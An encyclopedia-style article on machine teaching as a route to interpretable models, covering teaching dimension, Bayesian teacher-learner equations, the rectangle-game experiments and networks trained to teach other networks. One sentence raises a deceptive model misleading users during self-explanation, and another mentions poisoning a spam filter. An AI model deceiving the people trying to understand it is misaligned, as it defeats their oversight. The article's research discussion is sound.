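# Teaching by example as a way to make machine-learning models understandable

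## What it means to explain a model by teaching

Teaching by example is a way to explain a machine-learning model by showing people a small number of cases, chosen to help them work out how the model behaves or what it has learned. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to data. A large neural network has millions or billions of these numbers, and someone who read them all would still not know what the network would do with a new photograph. Much of the research on explaining such models involves annotating individual decisions, for instance by highlighting the part of an X-ray that influenced a diagnosis. Teaching by example draws instead on cognitive psychology and on a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how few examples are needed to convey an idea.

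The teacher is the person or program that chooses or constructs the examples, and the learner is the person or program that infers something from them. An example is usually an item with a label, such as a photograph and the word "dog". A concept is a rule that classifies every item in some domain as one thing or not, such as dog or not a dog. The choice of examples strongly affects how quickly the learner infers the concept. In an illustration from OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), a person guessing at a hidden rectangle identifies it much faster from points at its corners than from random points inside it.

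### Machine learning in reverse

Ordinary machine learning starts with data and looks for a model that fits. Machine teaching starts with the model, or whatever else the learner should end up with, and looks for the data from which a given learner will reach it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write this as one problem nested inside another. The learner turns a set of examples D into a conclusion θ̂. The teacher, who knows how the learner does this, picks the D that minimises

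TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D).

The risk measures how far the learner's conclusion is from the target. The cost is often just the number of examples, and η sets how heavily to penalize longer lessons.

A teacher who knows the answer often cannot pass it directly to the learner, and has to use examples instead. Zhu and colleagues give the case of a geologist who can tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She cannot copy the boundaries between them into a student's mind, so she shows rock samples, and a good account of how beginners learn would help her pick the right ones. Similarly, nobody can understand a trained neural network by reading its numbers, but anybody can look at examples of what it does. The same mathematics also covers hostile teachers, such as an attacker who sends specially written emails to a spam filter until it learns to let spam through.

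### Two examples or fifteen hundred

How short can a lesson be? Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a report whose journal version appeared in 1995, gave the standard measure. They imagine a class C of possible concepts, one of which is the target. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept needs the longest one:

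td(C) = max over c in C of (min over τ in T(c) of |τ|),

where T(c) is the set of all teaching sequences for c and |τ| is the number of examples in the sequence τ.

For example, a learner might know that 1,000 points in a row, numbered from left to right, are white up to some cut-off and black after it. The learner doesn't know where the cut-off is. If point 600 is the last white one, the teacher can show point 600 labelled "white" and point 601 labelled "black", which rules out every other cut-off. A single example would leave other cut-offs possible, so the teaching dimension is two, and it would still be two with a million points.

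A learner that has no teacher but can ask for the colour of any point does best by halving the range of possible cut-offs with each question. It asks about point 500, learns that it is white, then asks about point 750. There are 999 possible positions and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so ten questions are enough. A learner that receives points at random needs far more examples, because it can be certain of the cut-off only after seeing both point 600 and point 601. If every draw is equally likely to produce any of the 1,000 points, it takes an average of 500 draws to see one of the two and another 1,000 to see the other, or 1,500 in total. Zhu and colleagues find the same pattern for a threshold on a continuous line. Locating it to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, around ten questions, or two examples from a teacher.

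Some concepts take many more examples to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which one concept accepts every item and each of the others accepts every item but one. To teach the concept without exceptions, the teacher has to show all the items, even if there are 1,000, since any item left out might be the exception. If this concept is removed from the class, the teaching dimension falls to one, because each remaining concept can be identified by showing its single exception. The number of examples needed therefore depends on which other concepts the learner thinks possible. This limits how well examples can explain a model. Two examples may show where a model's boundary lies, but no short list will convince a sceptic that the model never behaves unexpectedly.

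### What the teacher has to know

The two-point lesson works because the teacher knows something about how the learner reasons. Goldman and Kearns assume only that the learner chooses from the agreed class of concepts and never settles on one that contradicts an example. The teacher need not know the learner's method, but the lesson must succeed with every such learner. This requirement rules out cheating, in which the teacher and learner agree in advance that point 1 stands for the first concept on a list, point 2 for the second, and so on, so that one example is always enough, whatever its label. Theorists call this a coding trick or collusion. It becomes a practical problem when two neural networks train together as teacher and student, because they can develop a private code that means nothing to outsiders.

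Human learners are harder to predict. They overlook differences, forget, and bring expectations of their own. The learner model is the teacher's set of assumptions about how the learner draws conclusions from examples, and the lesson can only be as good as this model. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, Zhu (2013) assumes that the teacher knows the learner's initial beliefs and how the learner revises them, and concedes that this is a strong assumption. In one of Zhu's examples, the learner, perhaps a child or a robot, cannot easily tell similar items apart. Zhu adds an effort term c/ε to the quantity the teacher minimises, where ε is the gap between the two examples and c is larger for a learner with poorer perception. That quantity becomes log ε + c/ε, and the best gap is exactly c, whereas for a sharp-eyed learner it was as small as possible. In the row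 of points, someone who cannot distinguish 600 from 601 may learn more from 590 and 610, at some loss of precision.

A teacher with a mistaken model of the learner can teach it the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a line y = θx but pulls its estimate of the slope towards zero. From one example (x, y) it estimates θ̂ = xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose that the true slope is 1 and λ is 1. The example (1, 1), which lies on the true line, leads this learner to a slope of ½. The teacher therefore shows (1, 2), which is not on the line, and the learner arrives at 1. The most effective example can therefore be a false one, which Zhu and colleagues note may raise ethical questions in education. If the learner's λ were actually 2, the same example would lead it to a slope of ⅔.

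A teacher unsure of λ usually checks on the learner along the way, for example by asking for a prediction on a new item, and revises its estimate from the reply. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied teachers that pick one example at a time for a learning algorithm while following its progress. The best examples tended to be easy early on and harder near the end. The learners were simple algorithms whose next step the teacher could calculate, which nobody can do for a person.

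### Post hoc explanation

Most methods for explaining models did not come from this theory. They produce post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's decision or behaviour. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts these with transparency, where a person understands the mechanism itself, but adds that the division is not absolute.

A few forms of explanation are common. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that most influenced the model's decision, and *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of computer vision, lists it among the popular methods in that field. Feature weights give each part of the input, such as a word or a blood-pressure reading, a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The best-known tools for this, LIME and SHAP, alter the input and record how the output changes, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes.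 A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the original around one case or across all cases. A prototype is an example picked because it shows a category clearly, such as a typical malignant tumour. Prototypes are not always post hoc. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, includes a network that uses similarity to prototypes to make its predictions.

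Every post hoc explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) puts it. It may not reflect how the model reached its result.

In principle, teaching begins somewhere else. A post hoc method usually starts from the model's decision and works back to what produced it, and the reader has to make of the result what they can. A teacher starts from what the learner believes now and looks for examples that will move those beliefs to the target. The test is what the learner can predict afterwards. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, put this into a formula:

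P_T(x | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | x) · P(x).

Θ is what the person should come to understand about the model, and x is a candidate explanation. The more likely the learner is to conclude Θ after seeing x, the more likely the teacher is to choose x. The last factor, P(x), can give more weight to explanations that are simple or easy to make.

Yang and colleagues argue that every explanation method has a learner model, whether or not its designers wrote one down. SHAP's feature weights suit a reader who adds them up as a linear model would. The saliency method RISE in effect uses the classifier itself as the learner, because it treats a region as important if the classifier still gives the same label when the rest of the picture is masked. A person may well see the masked picture differently, and only an experiment with people can show whether they do.

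The two approaches overlap because examples can teach people about a finished model, which makes the lesson a post hoc explanation. Researchers have compared such lessons with saliency maps in experiments on the same classifier. Language models have since made it conceivable for the model itself to do the teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should work out over a conversation what its user knows and misunderstands, and use this to help the user understand the model. Their illustrations are hypothetical, and they accept that the approach is a poor fit for high-stakes safety work because a deceptive model could mislead the user.

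### Fidelity, and what there is to teach

Researchers can measure how well a person understands a model by fidelity, which is how often the person correctly predicts what the model will do, whether or not the model is right. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) use the word this way in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* and distinguish it from accuracy, which is how often the person gives the true answer. Other researchers call fidelity simulatability.

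Suppose a model has learned the row of points slightly wrong. The colour changes from white to black after point 600, but the model answers "white" up to point 650. Someone who knows the true colours and understands the model will say that point 620 is black but that the model will answer "white". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, describe much the same picture, with a true boundary, the model's boundary and an area of error between them. They reviewed 32 studies that tested people's understanding of models, and found that each study's measures concerned the true boundary, the model's boundary or the area of error.

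These correspond to three things an example can teach. It can teach a fact about the world, as points 600 and 601 do when shown with their true colours. It can teach how a particular model behaves, as points 650 and 651 do when shown with the model's answers. It can also teach where the model is reliable. A teacher might show that the model is right about points 600 and 651 and wrong about 601 and 650, which is enough to locate the errors for a learner who expects them to lie in one unbroken stretch. What a person needs to learn depends on their job. A doctor choosing a treatment mostly wants the truth about the patient, while an auditor has to know what the model does and where it fails.

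Experiments can easily confuse understanding a model with knowing the right answers. If a model gives the true colour for 950 of 1,000 points, someone who knows the true colours but has never seen the model could answer with the truth every time and score 95% for fidelity. This person would be wrong about the model on exactly the 50 points where it errs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a version of this problem in tests where language models stand in for human participants. The model under study had got half of the test items wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. Language models that had seen only a description of the task and the names of the categories still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the model's errors without any information about it. Explanations added little to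 their scores. Poché and colleagues recommend weighting such tests towards the model's errors.

It also helps to tell participants plainly what to predict and to test them with and without the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question with a language model's answer, then asked what the model would say to an altered version of the question. Hong and Roth told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. People did better when they could also read the model's explanation of its original answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which used a second model to make the predictions, reports that such explanations carried useful information for every model it evaluated.

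People who can predict a model's output better do not necessarily know when to believe it. Chen and colleagues argue that most explanations derive from the model's own decision boundary. They prove that, without some assumption about what people already know about the task, explanations can improve how well people understand that boundary, but not how well they understand the correct answers or the model's errors. For example, learning that the model changes its answer after point 650 helps people judge whether 650 is correct only if they have some idea of where the change should be. In the experiments, participants who could not draw on such prior ideas were more likely to agree with the model's predictions.

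## The rectangle game: how people choose and read examples

The hidden rectangle in OpenAI's illustration comes from a psychology experiment. The cognitive scientists Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman presented the rectangle game at a conference in 2008, and *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes it in full. The teacher sees a rectangle on a square board and marks a few points, which become green circles if they are inside the rectangle and red crosses if they are outside. The learner sees only the marks and has to draw the rectangle. The game involves no machine-learning model, but it tests whether people choose and read examples in the way the theory of teaching assumes.

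A learner who only rules out rectangles that contradict the marks needs six well-placed points to identify the right one with certainty: two inside, at opposite corners, and four just outside, one for each side. In practice, two green circles at opposite corners can be enough. Larger rectangles would also contain both points, but a learner who considers why a helpful person chose those two will guess that they are corners.

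### What teachers and learners did

Seventy-three undergraduates at the University of Louisville each played without a partner. Eighteen of them began as teachers and chose two points for each of 30 rectangles. After adjustment for the size of each region, 87% of their points inside the rectangles fell in the corners, compared with 50% for random clicking. Of their points outside, 97% fell in the band closest to the rectangle, compared with 33% for random clicking.

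These 18 people then became learners, and another 26 people played only as learners. All 44 believed that a teacher had picked the points they saw, but a program had placed the points in preset patterns. The experiment therefore measured how people interpreted the points, not how often they found the right rectangle. When both points were inside the rectangle, people in both groups tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. The remaining 29 participants had no teacher. They picked two places on the board themselves and found out whether each was inside the rectangle, and they showed no preference for rectangles with the points in the corners.

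This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the people without a teacher saw different points, which they had picked blindly. Second, a learner who thinks the points are random draws from inside the rectangle should also favour a fairly tight rectangle, because two random points in a large rectangle would usually lie further apart. Shafto and colleagues accept that this simpler assumption explains part of the result.

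They dealt with both problems in another experiment, using invented objects called widgets, which were cards with a line on them. Most of the lines were close to 14.5 mm long. Twenty-eight people looked at 27 widgets and picked three to teach somebody the range of lengths. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, whereas random draws would mostly be medium. Then 84 other people each saw three widgets, selected either by a teacher or at random, and judged whether further lines could be widgets too. The experimenters separately varied what they told people about how the three had been chosen.

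People who believed that a teacher had chosen the widgets accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind of selection they saw. They apparently took the shortest and longest lines as deliberate limits. The narrowest judgements came from people who saw a random selection and thought a teacher had chosen it. Random selections tend to bunch near the middle, so these people mistook a range produced by chance for a deliberate one.

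Experience as a teacher also affected how people read examples. When a pair in the rectangle game had one point inside and one outside, former teachers put the inside point in a corner of their rectangle, where a helpful teacher would have placed it. People who had only been learners tended to do the opposite. In a further experiment, about cause and effect, former teachers showed all four of the effects that Shafto and colleagues had predicted, and the others showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that former teachers may remember what they would have shown, so they don't have to work out the teacher's reasoning afresh.

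### Two equations that depend on each other

Shafto and colleagues describe an ideal teacher and an ideal learner with one equation each. The teacher chooses an example e, which may be a set of several points, to convey a concept c:

P_teacher(e | c) ∝ P_learner(c | e)^α.

Yang and colleagues later adapted this rule to choose examples that explain image classifiers. The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favors better examples. At α = 0 the teacher is equally likely to pick any example that fits the concept, and as α grows the teacher comes closer to always picking the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

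The learner then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P_learner(c | e) ∝ P_teacher(e | c) · P(c).

P(c) is how likely the learner thought the concept was before seeing the example. The other factor is the chance that a helpful teacher would choose that example, whereas in most theories of learning it would be the chance of meeting the example at random.

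Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so one has to start with a guess, usually a teacher who makes no effort to help and picks at random, with equal probability, from the examples that fit the concept. One then works out what a learner would conclude from this teacher's examples, what a helpful teacher would show that learner, what a learner would conclude from that, and so on until the answers stop changing, which is called a fixed point. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) cites a proof that the process always reaches a fixed point when the concepts and examples are discrete. People don't have to go through these steps consciously, and Shafto and colleagues leave open how people reach their answers.

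The equations usually have many solutions, so the starting point matters. One solution can be a private code, but starting from examples that fit the concept prevents this. An example that does not fit starts with zero probability, and applying the equations repeatedly never raises it.

### A worked example with four points

A smaller version of the game uses four points on a line, numbered 1 to 4. The concept is a run of two or more neighbouring points. The six possible runs are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4, and they are equally likely. The teacher shows two different points from inside the run, and α is 1.

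Suppose the run is 1–4 and the teacher draws evenly, showing each of the six pairs of points with probability 1/6. A learner who sees points 1 and 3 can narrow the run to 1–3 or 1–4. The run 1–3 contains only three pairs, so the teacher would show this one with probability 1/3, compared with 1/6 for the run 1–4. The learner therefore assigns 1–3 a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6), or 0.67, and 1–4 a probability of 0.33. A learner who sees points 1 and 4 is certain that the run is 1–4, because no other run contains both.

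A helpful teacher does these sums for every pair and favours the pairs that give the true run the most belief:

| Points shown | Chance when drawn evenly | Learner's belief in 1–4 | Chance after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

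The beliefs add up to 1.98, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The chance that the teacher shows the two end points has risen from 1/6 to about 0.51. A stricter teacher, with α = 2, would show them with probability 0.80.

The learner can now take the teacher's helpfulness into account. By the same method, a teacher conveying the run 1–3 shows points 1 and 3 with probability 0.62, while a teacher conveying 1–4 shows them with probability only 0.17, because points 1 and 4 would usually be better. A learner who sees 1 and 3 therefore gives the run 1–3 a probability of 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.17), or about 0.79, up from 0.67.

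After a second round, the teacher's 0.51 becomes 0.65 and the learner's 0.79 becomes 0.84. Both numbers approach 1 with more rounds. At the fixed point, the teacher always shows the ends of the run, and the learner always takes the two points as the ends. The corners of a rectangle work in the same way. The early rounds often produce most of the improvement. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) had neural networks play the rectangle game and found that one round was enough to produce examples that made sense to people.

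### When the learner misjudges the teacher

The learner's extra confidence is justified only if the teacher is choosing examples to help. If the run is again 1–4, but the teacher draws points uniformly at random and happens to show 1 and 3, a learner who expects no help still gives the true run a probability of 0.33. A learner who expects one round of helpful reasoning gives it 0.21, and one who has reasoned all the way to the fixed point rules it out. The reverse mistake does less harm. If a helpful teacher shows 1 and 3 to convey the run 1–3, a learner who expects no help gives the true run a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for a learner who expects one round of helpful reasoning.

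Milli and Dragan studied this asymmetry for robots that learn what people want by watching them. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. A *literal* person just walks to the destination, and takes grass or pavement equally often if the grass is allowed. A *pedagogic* person wants to teach the robot, so always walks on the grass if it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that a ban on walking on the grass is as likely as not, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that people are literal, now puts the chance of a ban at 2/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that people are teaching it, is certain of the ban, and may well be wrong if the person was literal.

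Milli and Dragan proved that the pattern holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same goal. Write U(H, R) for how well a person H and a robot R do together, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

U(H_P, R_P) ≥ U(H_P, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_P).

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot improve the result. The pedagogic person chooses actions to suit the literal robot, so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. And the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a robot that assumes help from a literal person never does better than one that misses the help a pedagogic person gives. The two can tie, however. In the four-point game, both kinds of learner make the same best guess for every pair after one round and differ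 only in their confidence.

Milli and Dragan then tried this out on data from 60 people, collected for *Showing versus doing* (2016). The participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth ten points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player two points per step. Some participants played only for points. Others acted as teachers. They knew that another person would see their route and use it to work out which colours were safe, and they earned a bonus based on that person's score. The teachers tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over them.

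Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal and a pedagogic program, which each had to infer the correct combination of safe and costly colours from eight possibilities. As the proof implies, the pedagogic program did worse with literal people than the literal program did with teachers. It also did slightly worse than the literal program on the teachers' routes, but this difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers that followed the equations exactly, the pedagogic program did better than the literal one.

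Real teachers evidently didn't always follow the equations. For 30% of the people in the teaching group, a model of someone just walking to the goal fitted the route better than the model of a teacher did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic program's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal program's hardly changed. The pedagogic program was still more accurate than the literal one, so the mixture explains only part of the result, and they could not identify what explains the rest.

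Giving the pedagogic program a more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show why accuracy may not be enough. Suppose one action is ambiguous between two goals and another occurs only with one of them. A model can predict behaviour well overall by getting the frequency of the unambiguous action right, but the robot can infer the goal from that action anyway. The robot needs the model when the action is ambiguous, and if the model is wrong about that action, the robot makes mistakes.

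These results are a warning about learners that rely too much on a teacher's helpfulness, but they don't contradict the findings from the rectangle game, where teachers choose examples only to teach. The people crossing the grid also had to earn points along their route, so they could have taken a step either to teach or to score.

### When the teacher misjudges the learner

The equations also assume that the teacher knows which concepts the learner is considering. This is easy in the rectangle game, because everybody knows that the answer is a rectangle. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) used a task where it is harder. There are five blocks, and a machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it. Twenty adults who knew the rule each made a set of examples for someone who did not. They averaged 8.2 examples, well above the minimum of three,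 and averaged 6.05 out of 7 when rating their confidence that the learner would succeed.

Each set went to ten new people, who then predicted for all 31 combinations of blocks whether the machine would light up. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. Forty-five were looking for the wrong kind of rule. Some of them thought the distance between the blocks mattered, and others thought the letters had to spell an English word.

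To find out whether the examples were the problem, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a simulated learner that followed the equations. When this learner considered only the 30 simplest rules, such as "B", "B and E" or "B or E", it became confident of the right one from 15 of the 20 teachers' examples. When it considered 120 rules, including some that mixed "and" with "or", it did so from only five teachers' examples. The examples worked well for a learner that considered few rules, and the teachers seem to have had such a learner in mind. In a second study, Aboody and colleagues first showed new learners how two similar machines worked, so they would consider only combinations of blocks. These learners did better with the same examples.

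### Which pictures people choose

Teachers do not always choose examples near the edge of a concept. In a 1997 experiment that Shafto and colleagues re-examined, people taught categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart near the boundary, and they preferred examples well away from it. The equations gave a similar pattern when the modeled learner could confuse similar items. This matches Zhu's result that a learner with poor perception needs examples that are further apart.

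When people teach with pictures, they have to choose between typical examples and varied ones. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to imagine they were training astrobiologists to recognise three alien species. The members of each species changed gradually from one creature into another, in features such as colour, shape and size. Participants saw a range of pictures of one species and chose one, two or three to teach it with.

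When people could choose only one picture, they most often chose the midpoint of the range (26% of trials), followed by the two ends (12.5% each). With two pictures, they most often chose the two ends. With three, they most often chose the two ends and the midpoint, much like the short, medium and long widgets.

Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with those of four strategies that a program can follow. The program uses an image-recognition network, trained beforehand on ordinary photographs, to measure how similar two pictures are. The errors in the table are how far each strategy's choices were from people's, on average, in how typical and how spread out they were, on scales from 0 to 1. These errors are for a network called ViT.

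| Strategy | What the program picks | Error for two pictures | Error for three pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypicality | The pictures most similar on average to all the others | 0.425 | 0.517 |
| Joint representativeness | A set such that every picture is close to one of those chosen | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Diversity | Pictures as different from one another as possible | 0.180 | 0.039 |
| Combination | The set with the highest sum of joint representativeness and diversity | 0.063 | 0.040 |

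The combination matched people's choices best for two pictures, and for three it did about as well as joint representativeness and diversity. With ResNet, an older kind of network, joint representativeness matched best for two pictures and the combination for three. Picking the most typical pictures was by far the worst match in every case, because it produces several pictures that look alike. Diversity alone picks the two ends, which was also the pair people chose most often, but many people chose less extreme pairs.

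All four strategies depend only on how the pictures resemble one another and include no model of the learner. Qiu and colleagues did not compare them with the teacher-learner equations. The species also varied along a single dimension, which real categories rarely do. Nobody tried to learn from the chosen pictures, so the study describes what people think makes a good example but does not test whether they are right.

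## A neural network that learns to teach another

The four strategies that Qiu and colleagues compared pick examples by a fixed rule. A neural network can instead learn to pick examples by trying them out on a second network and checking what that network infers. But examples that teach a network very well can make no sense to a person. Milli and colleagues worked on this problem in 2017. They trained a teacher network to choose examples for a student network, then checked whether the examples also made sense to people. OpenAI presented their solution to a wider audience in February 2018.

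### How a private code develops

The student receives examples one at a time and guesses the concept after each. The teacher knows the concept, sees the student's latest guess and supplies the next example. A loss function measures how far the guess is from the concept, and training adjusts the networks to reduce this loss. At the time, researchers usually trained networks to communicate through joint training, which adjusts all the networks at once.

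Joint training rewards the teacher and student for a correct guess, however they reach it. For example, four numbers describe a rectangle that runs from 2 to 8 across and from 1 to 5 up, and two points also consist of four numbers. The teacher could show the corners (2, 1) and (8, 5), but it could also send the same numbers in another order, as the points (5, 8) and (1, 2), which both lie outside the rectangle. A student trained alongside this teacher would learn to put the numbers back in order and would guess the rectangle perfectly. Only four of the 24 possible orders show opposite corners, and more elaborate scrambling would work too. The loss is zero for all of these codes, so training doesn't favor the ones that show corners.

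The same can happen with pictures. In an illustration from Milli and colleagues, a jointly trained teacher conveys "dog" with a giraffe and "Siamese cat" with a hippo. Other researchers had tried to make the messages between networks easier to read by limiting the number of symbols, limiting how much the sender could memorise, or adding a second task such as labelling images, but the messages could still be hard to interpret. It is also unclear how to limit symbols in teaching by example, where each example usually has a fixed length already, like the coordinates of a point, or has to come from a given set.

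### What theorists had tried to forbid

Theorists had encountered private codes much earlier, known as coding tricks, but never agreed on a definition. The most commonly accepted one, according to *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), is still a proposal that Goldman and Mathias made in 1996. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) states it as two conditions. The teacher's examples must have true labels, and a student that identifies a concept from those examples must still identify it after receiving any further examples with true labels.

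A student that draws the smallest rectangle around the points it has seen passes this test, because adding another point inside the rectangle doesn't change the rectangle. The scrambled code fails immediately if the teacher presents (5, 8) and (1, 2) as points inside the rectangle.

The superset condition still allows some arbitrary conventions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe four points in a ring and four concepts, each consisting of two neighbouring points. The teacher can convey each concept with a single point if the student takes it to mean "this point and the next one clockwise". Extra true examples never mislead this student, so this teacher and student meet the condition. But an outsider who sees point 2 cannot tell whether it stands for points 2 and 3 or points 1 and 2, and an anticlockwise convention would have worked just as well.

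*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) sets a different condition. It requires a teaching method to work the same way if someone renumbers the items or concepts, or swaps an item's two labels. This rules out the crudest trick, an agreed numbering of items and concepts. It also rules out the clockwise convention, because numbering the ring in the opposite direction would make that convention anticlockwise.

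A teaching method can meet one of the two conditions but not the other. For example, three points in a row might be white up to a cut-off and black after it. For a learner who assumes nothing about the teacher, the shortest lesson for a cut-off after point 1 is "1 is white, 2 is black". No other cut-off has a shortest lesson that contains "1 is white", so a learner who expects one of these lessons can identify the cut-off from that example alone. Similarly, "3 is black" is enough for a cut-off after point 2. Zilles and colleagues count this as fair cooperation because it follows from a general rule and needs no agreement about numbering. But the method breaks the superset condition, because a learner who receives both examples cannot choose between the two cut-offs.

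Milli and colleagues also mention proposals that give the teacher and student incompatible sets of hypotheses, or that require the student to learn transformed versions of every concept. They changed how the networks train and measured whether the examples became easier to understand, instead of adopting any of these definitions.

### Train the student, then freeze it

The remedy has two steps. In the first, the student learns alone from random examples of each concept, such as random points inside a rectangle. In the second, the student's adjustable numbers stay fixed, and the teacher learns which examples lead this particular student to the right guess. Write L(c, ĉ) for the loss when the concept is c and the student guesses ĉ:

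Step 1: choose the student S to minimise the average of L(c, S(e₁, …, e_K)), where each e is a random example of c.

Step 2: keep S fixed and choose the teacher T to minimise the average of L(c, S(e₁, …, e_K)), where T picks each e.

Joint training uses only the second formula and chooses S and T together. Milli and colleagues call the two-step method "best response", the game theory term for the best strategy given a fixed opponent or partner.

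The order matters because the student sees only points inside the rectangle in the first step, so it learns to guess only rectangles that contain the points it is shown. If the teacher later shows a point outside the rectangle, the student stretches its guess to include that point and gets the answer wrong. The teacher therefore learns to show only points inside, without being programmed to. Among those points, the corners are the most informative for this student. The random examples have taught the student to treat an example in the ordinary way, as a point inside the rectangle, and the teacher can't change that.

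This corresponds to one pass through the teacher-learner equations, starting from random examples. In the four-point game, further rounds made the lesson sharper. But when Milli and colleagues tried additional best responses with their networks, the examples did not become more interpretable.

They also tried a compromise, in which the student learned from random examples first and then trained jointly with the teacher. The result was no more interpretable than joint training from scratch. Training the student on random examples first is evidently not enough if it can still change afterward. Joint training lacks the safeguard built into the equations, which exclude any example that doesn't fit the concept.

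### Four kinds of concept

Milli and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In each, the teacher had two examples to convey the concept. The researchers compared its choices with random examples, with those picked by a strategy they considered intuitive, and with those of a jointly trained teacher.

The first task was a version of the rectangle game that used only points inside the rectangle. The student first trained on ten random points per rectangle, and the teacher then learned to show it points close to opposite corners, as people do. When the student and teacher trained together instead, the student also found the rectangle from two points, but those points had no clear relation to the rectangle, so a person could not follow the examples.

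In another task, the concept was a distribution of line lengths with two peaks, much as "lamp" covers both desk lamps and floor lamps. The student had to locate both peaks, which could be anywhere between 0 and 20. The teacher learned to show one line at each peak. Two random examples work poorly because half the time both come from the same peak, which leaves the student with no information about where the other one is.

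The third task used small pictures of shapes that varied in size (three values), colour (three), outline (square or circle) and border (present or absent). A concept fixed one, two or three of these properties, as in "red" or "red circle". The intuitive strategy is to show two pictures that share only the required properties. To teach "red", the teacher showed a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one. The teacher's examples followed this strategy in 87% of cases, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for joint training. Random examples sometimes follow the strategy by chance, especially when the concept leaves few properties free. Two random red pictures differ in size, outline and border one time in six, but if only the border is free, two random examples differ in it half the time.

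A theoretical argument also supports this strategy. Zilles and colleagues consider a learner who sees two positive examples, 0100 and 0111, in which each digit records whether something has a certain property. These examples fit a concept with no requirements, but most people would probably guess that the first digit must be 0 and the second 1, because a helpful teacher would have varied any digit that didn't matter. With this reasoning, two examples can teach any such concept, however many properties there are.

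The last task used a hierarchy of concepts. Milli and colleagues took the branches for apes, parrots and cats from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which gave 16, 19 and 57 concepts. An existing image-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers for the student. The teacher could show only photographs from the lowest level of the hierarchy, such as siamangs or orangutans, and had to convey categories above it. The intuitive strategy is to pick two animals whose closest shared category is the target. An orangutan and a siamang together suggest "ape", while a siamang and a gibbon suggest the narrower "lesser ape". The teacher did this every time. A jointly trained teacher did so in at most 20% of cases, less often than random choice.

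These scores depend on what the researchers thought intuitive. For rectangles, the experiments with people support their judgment, and for properties the support comes from the argument about constant digits. The method's robustness is harder to judge. Milli and colleagues describe the networks only as deep recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one example to the next, and the amount and order of the student's training varied between tasks.

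### What people learned from the network's examples

Milli and colleagues also tested two of the tasks on human learners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Sixty people took the line-length test. Each of the ten concepts had peaks at two of the lengths 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Half the participants saw two random lines from each concept, and the other half saw the two that the teacher had chosen. They then rated how likely each of five new lines was to belong to the concept. The researchers counted a concept as learned only if a participant rated the two likely lines above the middle of the scale and the three unlikely ones no higher than the middle.

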